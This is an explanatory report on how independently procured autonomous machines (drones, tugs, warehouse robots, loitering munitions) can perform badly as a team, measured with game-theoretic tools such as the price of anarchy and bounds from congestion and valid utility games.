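# Integrating independently procured autonomous machines into a team without harmful interactions

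## What is the problem, and how is the loss measured?

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle or software agent that selects its own actions without a person steering each one. Companies and universities mostly develop these machines one kind at a time, such as a drone that searches an area or a ground vehicle that carries supplies. Buyers often want several kinds, from several suppliers, to work on the same job. The *integrator* combines them into a team and is responsible for the team's result. Even if every machine meets its own specification, the team may do far worse than the same machines could have done.

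A *standalone machine* is one that its developer designed and tested to do its task alone. A *harmful teaming interaction* occurs when machines affect one another in a way that makes the team's result worse than they could have achieved. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides a way to measure this loss.

### How standalone machines end up in teams

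Defence buyers discuss the problem most openly. The United States Department of Defense led the world's research and development during the Cold War. Patt and Clark's *Plan For Integrating Uncrewed And Other Emerging Technologies Into US Military Forces* describes how the centre of innovation has since moved to private firms, making the military more of a customer than an inventor. The paper also explains that uncrewed vehicles are cheap, and therefore attractive, because they lack robust self-defence and perform only a narrow set of functions. One vehicle alone cannot do much, so the buyer has to combine several into a team.

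Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, is a large-scale example of this pattern. A release from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) describes traditional and nontraditional companies supplying whole systems, components and software. MeriTalk reported that the department had considered more than 500 commercial firms. The US Army has since split the work between offices. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*, one office buys platforms and payloads, and another handles the software and architecture that join them.

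In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, opened a $100 million prize challenge for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for any make of vehicle (DIU, 2026). The stated aim, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, is to have unmanned systems work as a single unit even though they weren't designed to cooperate. Evaluators run live tests in rounds of increasing complexity and drop vendors that fail a round.

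### Molloy's statement of the problem

Timothy Molloy, an engineer at the Australian National University, describes the integrator's problem in *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* (*Australian Army Journal*, Volume XXII, Number 1, Australian Army Research Centre, 2026). Molloy expects armies to take many machines from industry and academia, whose developers may have conceived them as standalone systems without robust interfaces to people or other machines. Molloy argues that armies should integrate these machines so that their interactions do not produce a large "price of anarchy", which is roughly the loss that comes from each machine pursuing its own objective.

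The article is long but states the demand in only one sentence, with no method, bound or trial. Most of it describes a broader framework for teams of humans and machines facing an adversary. Each agent estimates the others' positions, goals and knowledge, builds a game from those estimates, solves it and acts on the solution.

Two of its other points, on goal alignment and assurance, matter to the integrator. Molloy wants designers to craft the agents' objectives so that teammates avoid bad outcomes even when they cannot explicitly coordinate, which matters most where communications are patchy or disrupted. Researchers have put considerably more effort into aligning teammates' goals than into how a machine should then choose what to do. Assurance means having grounds to trust a machine before anyone relies on it. Limiting each machine to a finite set of actions would make it more predictable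 and the game easier to solve, but Molloy leaves the implications for testing, verification and validation to future work.

For the longer term, Molloy advises the Army to make sure that new machines incorporate game-theoretic considerations from the start. This is sensible advice for a customer who commissions machines, but it does little for one who buys a finished drone, which is the situation the sentence about procurement describes.

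### The prisoner's dilemma

A *game* is any situation in which several agents make choices and each agent's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The *machine objective* is the quantity that a machine's decision rule is designed to maximise or minimise. The *team objective* is the quantity by which the integrator judges the whole team. Molloy uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain what happens when these objectives differ. Two prisoners must each stay silent or testify, without communicating and without caring about the other's sentence.

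| Choices | A's years in prison | B's years in prison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A silent, B testifies | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A testifies, B silent | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both testify | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each prisoner can be treated as a machine whose objective is to minimise its own sentence, while the team's objective is to minimise their combined sentence. If B stays silent, A serves one year by staying silent and none by testifying. If B testifies, A serves three years by staying silent and two by testifying. A therefore serves less time by testifying, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both testify.

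That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of choices in which no agent can do better by its own objective by changing its choice alone. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, write the condition for agents that maximise something. Let $U_i$ be the objective of agent $i$, $a^{ne}$ the equilibrium choices and $a^{ne}_{-i}$ the choices of everyone except $i$. Then for every agent $i$ and every alternative $a_i$ open to it,

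$$U_i(a^{ne}) \geq U_i(a_i, a^{ne}_{-i}).$$

For agents that minimise a cost, such as years in prison, the inequality turns round.

An outcome is a *Pareto optimum* if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual silence is a Pareto optimum, but mutual testimony is not, because silence would have spared each prisoner a year. Molloy presents the Pareto optimum as what the prisoners would reach by cooperating. That describes mutual silence, but the two lopsided outcomes are also Pareto optimal, since any change would make the prisoner who walks free worse off. In those outcomes the prisoners serve three years in total, one more than under mutual silence. Pareto optimality is therefore too weak a target for an integrator, who has to specify the team objective. Here the objective is to minimize total years served, which are 4 at the equilibrium and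 2 at the best outcome, so the ratio is 4/2 = 2.

### A difference, a ratio or a fraction

Molloy describes the price of anarchy as an additional cost, which for the prisoners would be two years in total. The technical literature uses a ratio instead of a difference. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, define it as the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum, which is the best result for everyone taken together. They originally called it the "coordination ratio".

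Measuring the sentences in months instead of years changes the difference from 2 to 24 but leaves the ratio at 2. Adding a year to every sentence in the table leaves the difference at two years but lowers the ratio to 6/4, or 1.5. A ratio therefore lets an integrator compare tasks in different units, but it depends on what counts as zero. An integrator who includes the fuel that the machines would burn anyway will report a smaller price of anarchy for the same behaviour.

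The measure uses the worst equilibrium because a game can have several equilibria. Earlier studies had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou object that this assumes some implicit coordination. Their objection fits the integrator's case well, because nothing steers machines from firms that have never spoken to each other towards the best equilibrium.

Many team tasks have a value to maximize rather than a cost to minimize. For these, Paccagnan and colleagues divide the value of the worst equilibrium by the best attainable value, which gives a number between 0 and 1, where higher is better. They also call this ratio the price of anarchy, but this report calls it the *efficiency guarantee* to distinguish it from the ratio used for costs.

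For example, two drones might have two areas to search, worth 10 and 6, where a second drone over the same area adds nothing. Each developer considered only one drone and set its machine objective to the value of the area it searches. Both drones fly to the area worth 10, and neither would gain by its own objective from moving. The team collects 10 out of a possible 16, a fraction of 0.625. If the second area were also worth 10, both drones searching the same area would still be an equilibrium, because neither would gain by its own objective from moving, but the team would collect 10 out of a possible 20, or one half.

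A guarantee therefore has to cover a whole family of problems. Paccagnan and colleagues take the lowest fraction over every problem in the family because they assume the designer does not know how many agents there will be, what resources they will share or which actions each will have. A supplier that sells drones for use in teams it will never see is in much the same position.

Even papers that use a ratio define it differently. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) measures cost, so a lower figure is better. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) measures value but puts the optimum in the numerator, so a lower figure is better there too.

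| Measure | Calculation | Value when there is no loss | Example above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy (cost) | worst equilibrium ÷ lowest cost | 1, and rises with the loss | prisoners: 2 |
| Efficiency guarantee (value) | worst equilibrium ÷ best value | 1, and falls with the loss | drones, areas worth 10 and 6: 0.625 |
| Inverted ratio (value) | best value ÷ worst equilibrium | 1, and rises with the loss | the same drones: 1.6 |
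| Additional cost | equilibrium cost − lowest cost | 0, and rises with the loss | prisoners: 2 years |

All of these measures compare a team's result with the best that the same machines could achieve. A team with poor cameras may find very little and still have a price of anarchy of 1, if no better combination of choices was open to it. The measures also cover only equilibria. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou grant that agents do not easily reach a Nash equilibrium without coordination, and Paccagnan and colleagues rely on learning algorithms that can drive a team to one. A standalone machine with a fixed rule may never reach one, and the team can then do worse than its worst equilibrium, as two drones would if both hovered over the area worth 6.

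### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Unlike the agents discussed so far, much existing software does not respond to other agents as agents. It uses methods designed for a single decision-maker, which attribute any effect that does not follow directly from the machine's own action to nature. Molloy calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, a name taken from *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* by the political scientist Tsebelis (1989). Crusoe behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint, and then he had to reckon with somebody who could react to him.

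Tsebelis compares two decisions. A person without an umbrella wonders whether to go out, and the chance of rain is the same whatever that person does. A driver in a hurry wonders whether to speed, and the police may be about. If the police were a kind of weather, a higher fine would mean less speeding. But the police respond to drivers: they prefer to patrol when people speed and to save the effort when people do not. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because one side always has a reason to switch. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side randomises at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. The rate of speeding comes out as

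$$p^* = \frac{s}{g + s},$$

where $g$ is what the police gain by enforcing the law against a speeding driver and $s$ is what they save by not patrolling when everyone obeys. The fine does not appear in it.

In an invented example with $g = 3$ and $s = 1$, drivers speed a quarter of the time. If speeding gains a driver 1 on a clear road and loses the driver 4 when the police are there, the police patrol one fifth of the time, because at that rate, 1/(1 + 4), the driver's expected gain from speeding is zero. If the driver's loss rises to 9, the police patrol only one tenth of the time, and drivers still speed a quarter of the time.

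Bianco and Ordeshook both criticized the argument in an exchange with Tsebelis (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). Bianco held that the game should be modeled as repeated rather than played once. Ordeshook held that two-person games were not enough and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. The objections about repetition and the number of players apply to machine teams, whose members meet repeatedly and often number more than two, so the theorem about fines should not be carried over to them. The argument still supports the more modest point that how often another agent did something in the past may be a poor guide to what it will do once a machine starts to act on that figure.

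Molloy's article for the Australian Army Research Centre, *Towards Game-Theoretic Human-Machine Teaming*, gives a military example. Soldiers on a foot patrol suddenly stop or turn, perhaps because they have heard something that the machines with them have no sensor to detect. A machine that treats the halt as a random event carries on with its original task. At best, someone soon corrects it, and at worst, an adversary has found a weakness to exploit.

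Correcting the fallacy would not by itself eliminate the loss. Each prisoner reasons correctly about the other and still testifies. Similarly, a machine that models its teammates perfectly can still reach the same bad equilibrium if its objective leaves out their results.

### Exchanging data and fitting together

Two questions are easy to run together here. Can the machines exchange data? And do their choices fit together?

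Much of the effort in defence goes into data exchange. Defense One (2024) reported awards linked to Replicator for keeping drones in contact under heavy electronic warfare. The Pentagon made separate awards for software to coordinate swarms. Yamada and Schaefer (2025), in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, argue that the Pentagon needs a common standard. They model it on the USB plug, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Defense Executives Call for Unified Autonomy Standards*, and propose a universal layer for messages and tasking. Both work for companies that supply the Pentagon, though the need they describe is real enough.

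Communication alone does not remove the loss in these examples. If the two search drones have a perfect radio link, each learns that the other is heading for the area worth 10. That area is still worth 10 by its own objective, so it goes there anyway, and the team still collects 10 out of 16. If the drones have no radios but each is assigned a different area before take-off, the team collects all 16. Letting the prisoners talk does not change the sentences in the table, so each still does better by testifying unless they can bind each other to a promise. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou made a similar distinction between the loss caused by a lack of coordination and the loss caused by a lack of information.

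Machines can still need shared data to make good choices. If a drone's objective counted only ground that no other drone had covered, it would need the link to know where the others had been. An orchestrator like the one DIU is seeking could go further and assign the tasks itself, leaving the machines less to decide using their own objectives. But when the link drops and orders can't get through, each machine goes back to its supplier's decision rule. Molloy thought well-matched objectives mattered most in such patchy communications.

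## How can machines that work well alone work badly together?

A standalone machine's decision rule comes from trials in which no other machine was present. In slides for a workshop on getting autonomous systems to work together, the AI software company Stottler Henke (2025) offered a useful scale for how much two such systems interact. At Level 0, the systems and their effects never share a place or a domain, such as a radio band or a patch of sunlight, so they need no contact. At Level 1, they are not meant to cooperate, but they or their effects may meet, so they have to exchange enough information to avoid interfering with each other. At Level 2, they are meant to achieve something together.

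A supplier's solo trial is a Level 0 trial. The integrator then puts the same machine to work at Level 1 or Level 2, where at least four things can go wrong: machines can duplicate each other's work, correct the same error twice, reach opposite conclusions about the same object, or depend on each other with no means of managing the dependence. (The list isn't complete. Machines can also crowd a shared route, or learn conventions that clash.)

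### Duplicated effort

Both search drones from the earlier example fly to area A, worth 10, and leave area B, worth 6, unsearched.

A drone flying alone collects 10, the most a single drone can collect. For a team of one, the machine objective and the team objective are the same, so no solo trial can show a gap between them, however long or realistic it is. A buyer disappointed with the pair might order a third drone, which will pass the same trial but also fly to A and add nothing.

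The example assumes perfect sensors. With imperfect ones, a second search of A can find things the first missed, so overlap may even be the better choice. Suppose each drone has a chance $p$ of spotting whatever is in the area it searches, and that the two drones' misses are independent. Sending the second drone to A adds $10p(1-p)$ on average, while sending it to B adds $6p$. B is the better choice when $p$ is above 0.4.

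| Chance of spotting a target | Both drones search A | One drone searches each area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The drones' rule sends both of them to A in every row. With good sensors this costs the team a quarter of what it could have had, and with poor sensors it gives the best result available. So better sensors can turn a harmless decision rule into a wasteful one, and an integrator who simply bans overlap can make a team with poor sensors slightly worse. (Changing what each drone gets credit for is another possible remedy, with problems of its own.)

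A solo trial measures $p$ but can't show whether the drones' misses are independent. If both makers' cameras fail on the same camouflage, a second look adds almost nothing, and the drones should split up after all.

### Mutual overcorrection

The search drones go wrong because their objectives leave each other out. Machines can also go wrong when they share the team's objective exactly.

Imagine a barge that has drifted 10 metres off its line, and an autonomous tug that measures the offset and pushes the barge back by $k$ times that distance. If $e_t$ is the offset after $t$ pushes, then

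$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t.$$

The offset shrinks as long as $1-k$ lies between −1 and 1, so any $k$ between 0 and 2 works. A tug with $k = 1.2$ overshoots slightly each time, but it settles quickly because each push leaves only a fifth of the previous offset, on the other side of the line. If two such tugs push the barge, both measure the same offset and push at once, so each round multiplies the offset by $1-2k$, which is −1.4.

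| Round | Offset with one tug (m) | Offset with two tugs (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −27.4 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 38.4 |

Neither tug is faulty. A maker who tested either of them would see the barge within 10 centimetres of its line after three pushes.

The best tuning for one tug is a bad one for two. A single tug with $k = 1$ clears the whole error in one push, but two of them swing the barge from 10 metres on one side to 10 metres on the other indefinitely. A tug with $k = 0.5$ seems slow in a solo trial because each push removes only half the error, yet two of them clear it in one round. With $n$ identical tugs the limit is $k < 2/n$, so a maker who doesn't know how many tugs will be on the barge can't know whether a given setting is safe.

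Testing two copies of the same product may not reveal the problem either. When two tugs have different settings, the barge settles only if $k_1 + k_2$ is below 2. A maker whose tug has $k = 0.9$ could test a pair, get a factor of −0.8 and watch the barge settle. With another maker's tug at $k = 1.2$, the factor is −1.1 and the swings grow. The safety margin depends on both settings, and each supplier knows only its own.

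The price of anarchy doesn't capture this failure. In a single-round game where each tug chooses its push to minimize the remaining offset, every Nash equilibrium is a pair of pushes that adds up to exactly the right distance, which is also a best outcome. The tugs never reach an equilibrium because each follows a fixed rule that doesn't account for the other's push. Better position data wouldn't help, because each tug already has the barge's exact position but lacks the size of the other tug's push.

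The tugs could avoid this by taking turns, with no change to the machines or their settings. If the second tug waits, measures the offset again and then pushes, each push multiplies the offset by −0.2, leaving 4 per cent of it after both. TM Forum's *autonomy breaks without coordination*, from an industry body for network operators, lists "temporal conflicts", in which actions that are valid individually become unsafe because of their timing or sequence. It separates these from conflicts over objectives, over resources such as spectrum or energy, and over an operator's rules. It proposes a layer that compares each proposed action with the other agents' commitments before authorising it. Such a layer could detect the tugs' conflict if it added the two pushes together, but it would approve both if it only checked whether each push was sensible given the offset.

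### Conflicting assessments

In the cases so far, the machines' representations of the world have matched. Josh Wallin's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a fictional case in which they differ.

The year is 2035, and jamming is widespread in a war in eastern Europe. A surveillance drone at 5,000 metres spots what looks like a tank among trees. A commander sends the only two loitering munitions available, drones that can circle over an area before diving onto a target. They come from different manufacturers. On the way in, both classify the target with high certainty, one as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier. Their batteries are running low, the target is about to move, and jamming prevents them from asking a person.

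Wallin suggests several ways to resolve this but doesn't endorse any of them. The munitions could defer to the surveillance drone, on the assumption that it has the best sensors. They could call off the strike if there is any doubt. Or each could follow its own maker's logic. This last option looks poor when we work through what each rule would do.

| Rule | If the target is an enemy tank | If it is a friendly carrier |
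|---|---|---|
| Defer to the surveillance drone | Both strike | Both strike their own side |
| Any doubt cancels the strike | The tank escapes | Nobody is hit |
| Each follows its own logic | One strikes, and the tank may survive | One strikes its own side |

In the scenario, the commander needs both munitions to disable the target completely. If they disagree about the target and each acts on its own assessment, the team risks killing friendly troops or attacking a real tank with only half the force. The munitions will act this way by default if neither maker planned for a disagreement.

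A working data link doesn't resolve the disagreement. CNAS points out that the two munitions could share their classifications and still fail to agree on a course of action. For example, assume that enemy and friendly vehicles are equally likely to be there, that the munitions' errors are independent, and that each reports 95 per cent confidence in its own answer. If both figures are accurate, the odds are 19 to 1 for a tank and 19 to 1 against, which cancel to an even chance. But if the munition that reports a tank is right only 80 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence, its evidence is worth odds of only 4 to 1, and the chance that the target is a tank falls to 4 in 23, or about 17 per cent. The messages are identical in both cases. To combine them properly, each machine would need information about the reliability of the other's confidence figures, which a message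 field containing "0.95" doesn't provide.

The makers' own test results can only partly reveal the problem in advance. If two munitions each classify 95 per cent of test targets correctly as friend or enemy, they could disagree on anywhere from none of the targets, if they misclassify the same ones, to 10 per cent, if their errors never overlap. The only way to find the actual rate is to show both machines the same targets. Even that test would not show what the pair will do when they disagree.

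According to a CNAS (2025) release about Wallin's report, piloted systems benefit from intuition, training and communication, while autonomous systems can't fall back on informal coordination. Someone has to program their coordination beforehand, including between products from different vendors.

The scenario is invented, but automated weapons have hit their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In an earlier CNAS report, John Hawley attributes the losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures. They show that the outcome Wallin worries about doesn't require exotic technology, although both jets were crewed, so this wasn't a case of two autonomous machines interacting badly.

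### Unmanaged dependence

Even when their information and goals don't conflict, machines can work badly together because one needs something from another and has no way to get it. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, compare playing a piece of music alone with playing it as a duet. The notes may be the same, but duettists must also stay together, which takes more than skill at playing the notes. Johnson and Vera use the term *interdependence* for the relationships that players manage in order to stay together.

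Some dependence between machines is required, as when two machines need the same doorway or one needs the other's output. Some is optional but helpful, as when one machine sends another a progress report or a warning. In both cases, what one machine provides has to be something the other can use. A drone that broadcasts its next waypoint doesn't help a ground vehicle whose software has no use for waypoints. A solo trial of the drone would miss this problem because it would confirm only that the broadcast works.

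*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on what happens when designers add autonomy and neglect interdependence. In the simulation used, Blocks World for Teams (BW4T), a team must carry coloured blocks from nine rooms to a drop zone in a set order of colours. Players can't see each other and see only the blocks in the room they are in.

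Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played with one software agent, once at each of four levels of autonomy.

| Autonomy | What the person decides for the agent |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Every step, such as going to a room, entering it and picking up a block |
| Low | The same choices, but one command covers several steps |
| High | Which colour to find or deliver; the agent chooses where to search |
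| Full | Nothing, after a single command to achieve the goal |

The experimenters ruled out poor individual performance by using an agent that carried out every task efficiently, remembered everything it had seen and made no mistakes. But it told its partner only that it had finished an assigned task, not where blocks were or what it was about to do.

Participants ranked the agent as less demanding with each increase in its autonomy, and they gave it fewer commands. But they also ranked themselves as less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were far too strong to be due to chance.

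Coordination was worst at full autonomy. The agent blocked its partner from entering a room far more often than at any other level. The two players also wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour when the team needed only one of each, which hardly ever happened at the other levels. Teams lost ten blocks in the experiment by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them out of order, five of them at full autonomy. The agent was programmed not to make such mistakes, so its partner seems to have made more of them when the agent was fully autonomous.

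The experiment could not reliably measure how much this slowed the team. Average completion times followed the predicted curve, improving with autonomy up to a point and then getting worse, but the differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues explain that times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical penalty was about 30 seconds of redundant work. They add that full autonomy did not give the fastest time for 83 per cent of participants (20 of 24), but this is weak evidence against full autonomy. If the four autonomy levels made no difference, the same would be expected by chance for 75 per cent of participants (18 of 24).

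The error counts should also be read cautiously. Five lost blocks against three at the lowest level is a tiny sample, and the agent could choose its own block only at full autonomy, so duplicated blocks could scarcely have appeared at other levels. The blocked doorways are better evidence, and so are the participants' judgements. 63 per cent thought the team did best at high autonomy, one step below full autonomy, which only 17 per cent chose. Those who preferred high autonomy said, among other reasons, that they could anticipate the agent and still had control.

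The results show that autonomy and poor coordination can occur together. But no participant played with a fully autonomous agent that announced which block it was fetching, so the experiment doesn't show how much a few simple messages would have improved coordination.

Measures of a machine's own activity can mislead anyone who writes a specification. The agent's idle time fell sharply as its autonomy rose, but teams entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks at every level. An evaluator who watched only the agent would have recorded a machine that was busier, needed less supervision and made no errors, and would have ranked full autonomy first.

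In *RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues report a second BW4T experiment, in which twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. Typically, about 60 per cent of their messages gave information that the task didn't strictly require, such as where a colour was or that somebody had just picked up a block. When the order of colours mattered little, people mostly discussed where things were and who should do what. As the order grew more complex, they mostly gave progress updates.

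This small study had no control group, and it recorded what people chose to share without measuring whether sharing made them faster. It still bears on what an integrator should ask for, because a developer who includes only the messages a machine needs to finish its own task would leave out most of what these players told each other. The mix of messages also changed with the task.

The first experiment paired a machine with a person and the second used only people, so neither tested the integrator's case, in which machines work with other machines. I expect machine pairs to be more fragile because, as Johnson and Vera point out, when a system lacks the skills for teamwork, the people around it have to notice and compensate.

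When a machine blocks a doorway, a student can wait, go elsewhere or guess what the machine is doing. A second machine can respond only as its maker programmed it to, and the maker may not have programmed any response to a blocked doorway.

### Friendly jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a real-world example of unmanaged dependence, though people operate much of the equipment. *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"*, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's account of Business Insider reporting, describes soldiers who destroy their own side's drones because they can't tell whose they are. Some shoot at any drone they see, some cut the fibre-optic cables that guide drones which don't use radio, and others switch on jammers that disable every radio-controlled drone in range.

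Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of drones and weapons, calls friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. That is one manufacturer's judgement, and nobody seems to know how many drones Ukraine loses this way.

The jammer and the drone interact at Stottler Henke's Level 1, since they share the radio spectrum but have no joint task. On a test range, a jammer can pass by stopping every radio-controlled drone, and a drone can pass by flying its route over a clear channel. When they operate in the same sector, the jammer makes the drone fail by doing what it was tested to do. A more powerful jammer would score better on the range but could bring down more friendly drones at the front.

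Not every such loss counts as a harmful teaming interaction. Rozhkov thinks the chaos of battle justifies such losses, and that it may be better to shoot down something that looks like a drone and is flying at you from less than 100 metres away. A soldier who knows nothing more may have no better choice. The avoidable part of the loss comes from missing information, which Ukrainian units are trying to supply. Drone operators sometimes message neighbouring units with the time and direction of a flight, and Delta, Ukraine's online battle-management system, has a layer for tracking the country's own drones. A jammer crew that knows a friendly drone is due has a reason to wait, whereas a radio link alone would not help the two search drones.

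## How large can the loss be?

The prisoners served twice the lowest possible total, and the two search drones collected 62.5 per cent of what was available. Those figures apply only to those examples. An integrator who doesn't yet know which machines will meet on which task needs a *bound*, a limit that the loss can't exceed in any problem of a given kind. Game theorists have found bounds for two kinds of problem that machine teams often face, those in which machines slow each other down by sharing a resource and those in which they cover the same ground.

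### A tunnel and a ring road

Suppose a large fleet of small delivery vehicles has to cross a site. The ring road always takes an hour. The tunnel takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of the fleet that uses it. Each vehicle tries to minimise its own travel time. The tunnel is no slower than the ring road even when the whole fleet uses it, so every vehicle takes the tunnel and every trip lasts an hour.

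An integrator who could assign the routes would do better. The average travel time is

$$(1-x)\cdot 1 + x\cdot x = 1 - x + x^2,$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3. The even split wouldn't last if the vehicles chose for themselves, because any vehicle on the ring road could save almost half an hour by switching to the tunnel.

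The example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, explains that its ratio of 4/3 is the worst possible for any network, however many roads or destinations it has, provided that travel times rise in a straight line with traffic and no single user is big enough to affect them.

Steeper congestion can. If the tunnel takes $x^d$ hours, every vehicle still uses it and still spends an hour, but the best split improves as $d$ rises. Minimising $1 - x + x^{d+1}$ gives a price of anarchy of

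$$\frac{1}{1 - d\,(d+1)^{-(d+1)/d}}.$$

| Degree $d$ | Share in the tunnel at the best split | Average time at the best split (hours) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.28 | 3.51 |

The ratio grows without limit as the degree $d$ rises, roughly in proportion to $d/\log d$, and again it is no higher in any larger network whose travel times have the same degree. A high degree describes a resource that works well until it is nearly full and then clogs quickly, as a doorway or a radio channel might. At degree 10, sending about a fifth of the vehicles round the ring road would cut the average trip by more than 70 per cent. An integrator should therefore find out how sharply each shared resource degrades near its capacity. Testing one machine alone is unlikely to show this, because a single machine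 rarely fills a shared resource.

### A handful of machines

Each robot in a team of three changes the congestion it meets, unlike a single car in a stream of traffic. Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) gives a limit of 5/2 for a finite number of players with linear costs.

Three warehouse robots are enough to reach this limit. Each robot has its own corridor and charging dock. Using a corridor or dock takes as many minutes as there are robots using it. Each robot can follow either a direct plan, through its own corridor to its own dock, or a roundabout plan, through both of the other robots' corridors to the next robot's dock.

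| Situation | Minutes in corridors | Minutes at the dock | Total for that robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three go direct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three go roundabout | 2 + 2 | 1 | 5 |
| One goes direct while the others go roundabout | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If all three robots take the roundabout plan, none can gain by switching alone, because its own corridor already has two robots in it and its own dock has one. The team then spends 15 minutes on a job that could take 6. The direct plans are also an equilibrium, but the robots' objectives don't guarantee that the team will settle on them.

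The limit depends on how the machines' plans overlap. Roughgarden notes that it falls back to 4/3 when every machine picks one route from the same set of parallel routes with linear costs, provided the machines don't choose at random. With polynomial costs of degree $d$, the limit for finite teams grows exponentially in $d$ but doesn't depend on the number of machines or the size of the network.

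### Tasks with diminishing returns

Searching, sensing and guarding have a different structure, with diminishing returns. A second camera on a gate, for example, adds less than the first. *Valid utility games*, which Adrian Vetta introduced in 2002, describe such tasks. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (Grimsman, Brown and Marden, 2022) sets out the conditions. Let $f$ be the team's value and $U_i$ the objective of machine $i$.

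1. The team's value has diminishing returns: an action adds no more to a larger set of actions than to a smaller one. Extra actions never reduce the value, and doing nothing is worth zero.
2. Each machine's objective is at least its *marginal contribution*, the team's value with its action minus the value without it.
3. The machines' objectives add up to no more than the team's value.

Under these conditions every Nash equilibrium is worth at least half of the best possible result, for any number of machines. The proof is short. Let $e$ be the equilibrium actions and $o$ the best ones, and imagine carrying out all the best actions on top of the equilibrium ones. Then

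$$f(o) \;\le\; f(o \cup e) \;\le\; f(e) + \sum_i \big[f(o_i, e_{-i}) - f(e_{-i})\big] \;\le\; f(e) + \sum_i U_i(o_i, e_{-i}).$$

The first step holds because extra actions do no harm, the next because of diminishing returns, and the last because of condition 2. Since $e$ is an equilibrium, no machine gains by switching from $e_i$ to $o_i$, so the final sum is at most $\sum_i U_i(e)$. By condition 3, that is at most $f(e)$. Hence $f(o) \le 2f(e)$.

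No better figure is possible for the whole class. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give a two-player example that translates easily into drones. A long-range drone can search either of two areas, each worth 10, and a short-range drone can search only the nearer one or stay on the ground. The long-range drone scores 10 wherever it goes. If it picks the nearer area, the short-range drone has nothing to add and stays put, so the team collects 10 out of 20. Neither drone can gain by changing its choice. (Chen and colleagues also found that the figure stays at one half for any mixture of selfish and altruistic players.)

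The guarantee often won't apply to a team of standalone machines. The original search drones break condition 3. When both fly to the area worth 10, each drone's objective counts the full 10, so their objectives add up to 20 while the team gets only 10. With $n$ such drones and $n$ areas of equal value, all the drones can stay over the same area because none would gain by leaving, and the team then gets $1/n$ of what it could have had. If drones over the same area divided its value between them, the condition would hold. In the example with areas worth 10 and 6, each would score 5 by staying together, so one would leave for the 6.

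A supplier can't check condition 3 by testing one machine, because it concerns the sum over all the machines. To check it, somebody has to compare the machines' objectives.

Even when the conditions hold, no number of extra machines guarantees the best value the original team could have achieved. Roughgarden shows that with $\ell$ copies of every machine, the worst equilibrium is worth at least $\ell/(\ell+1)$ of that optimum, so doubling the fleet guarantees two thirds of it.

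### When machines cannot see each other's choices

The one-half guarantee assumes that every machine knows what all the others are doing. Grimsman and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model each machine sees only some of its teammates and treats the rest as if they were absent. They sort the machines into *information groups*, whose members all see one another and see the same outsiders. If there are $\tau$ such groups, the guarantee is exactly

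$$\frac{1}{1+\tau}.$$

A fully connected team has one group, so its guarantee is 1/2. In a team of $n$ machines, losing only $n-1$ one-way links can, in the worst case, leave every machine in its own group and lower the guarantee to $1/(n+1)$. For example, a team of four machines has twelve one-way links. If three of the machines each lose sight of a different teammate, the guarantee drops from 1/2 to 1/5.

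The result applies when at least one link survives and the team settles into an equilibrium in which no machine randomises. It is a worst case over every objective that the three conditions allow, and Grimsman and colleagues had to craft odd objectives to reach it. They get a better guarantee for *consistent* objectives, under which seeing more teammates never raises the value a machine assigns to an action. With consistent objectives, such as marginal contribution, the four machines that lost three links keep a guarantee of at least 1/3.

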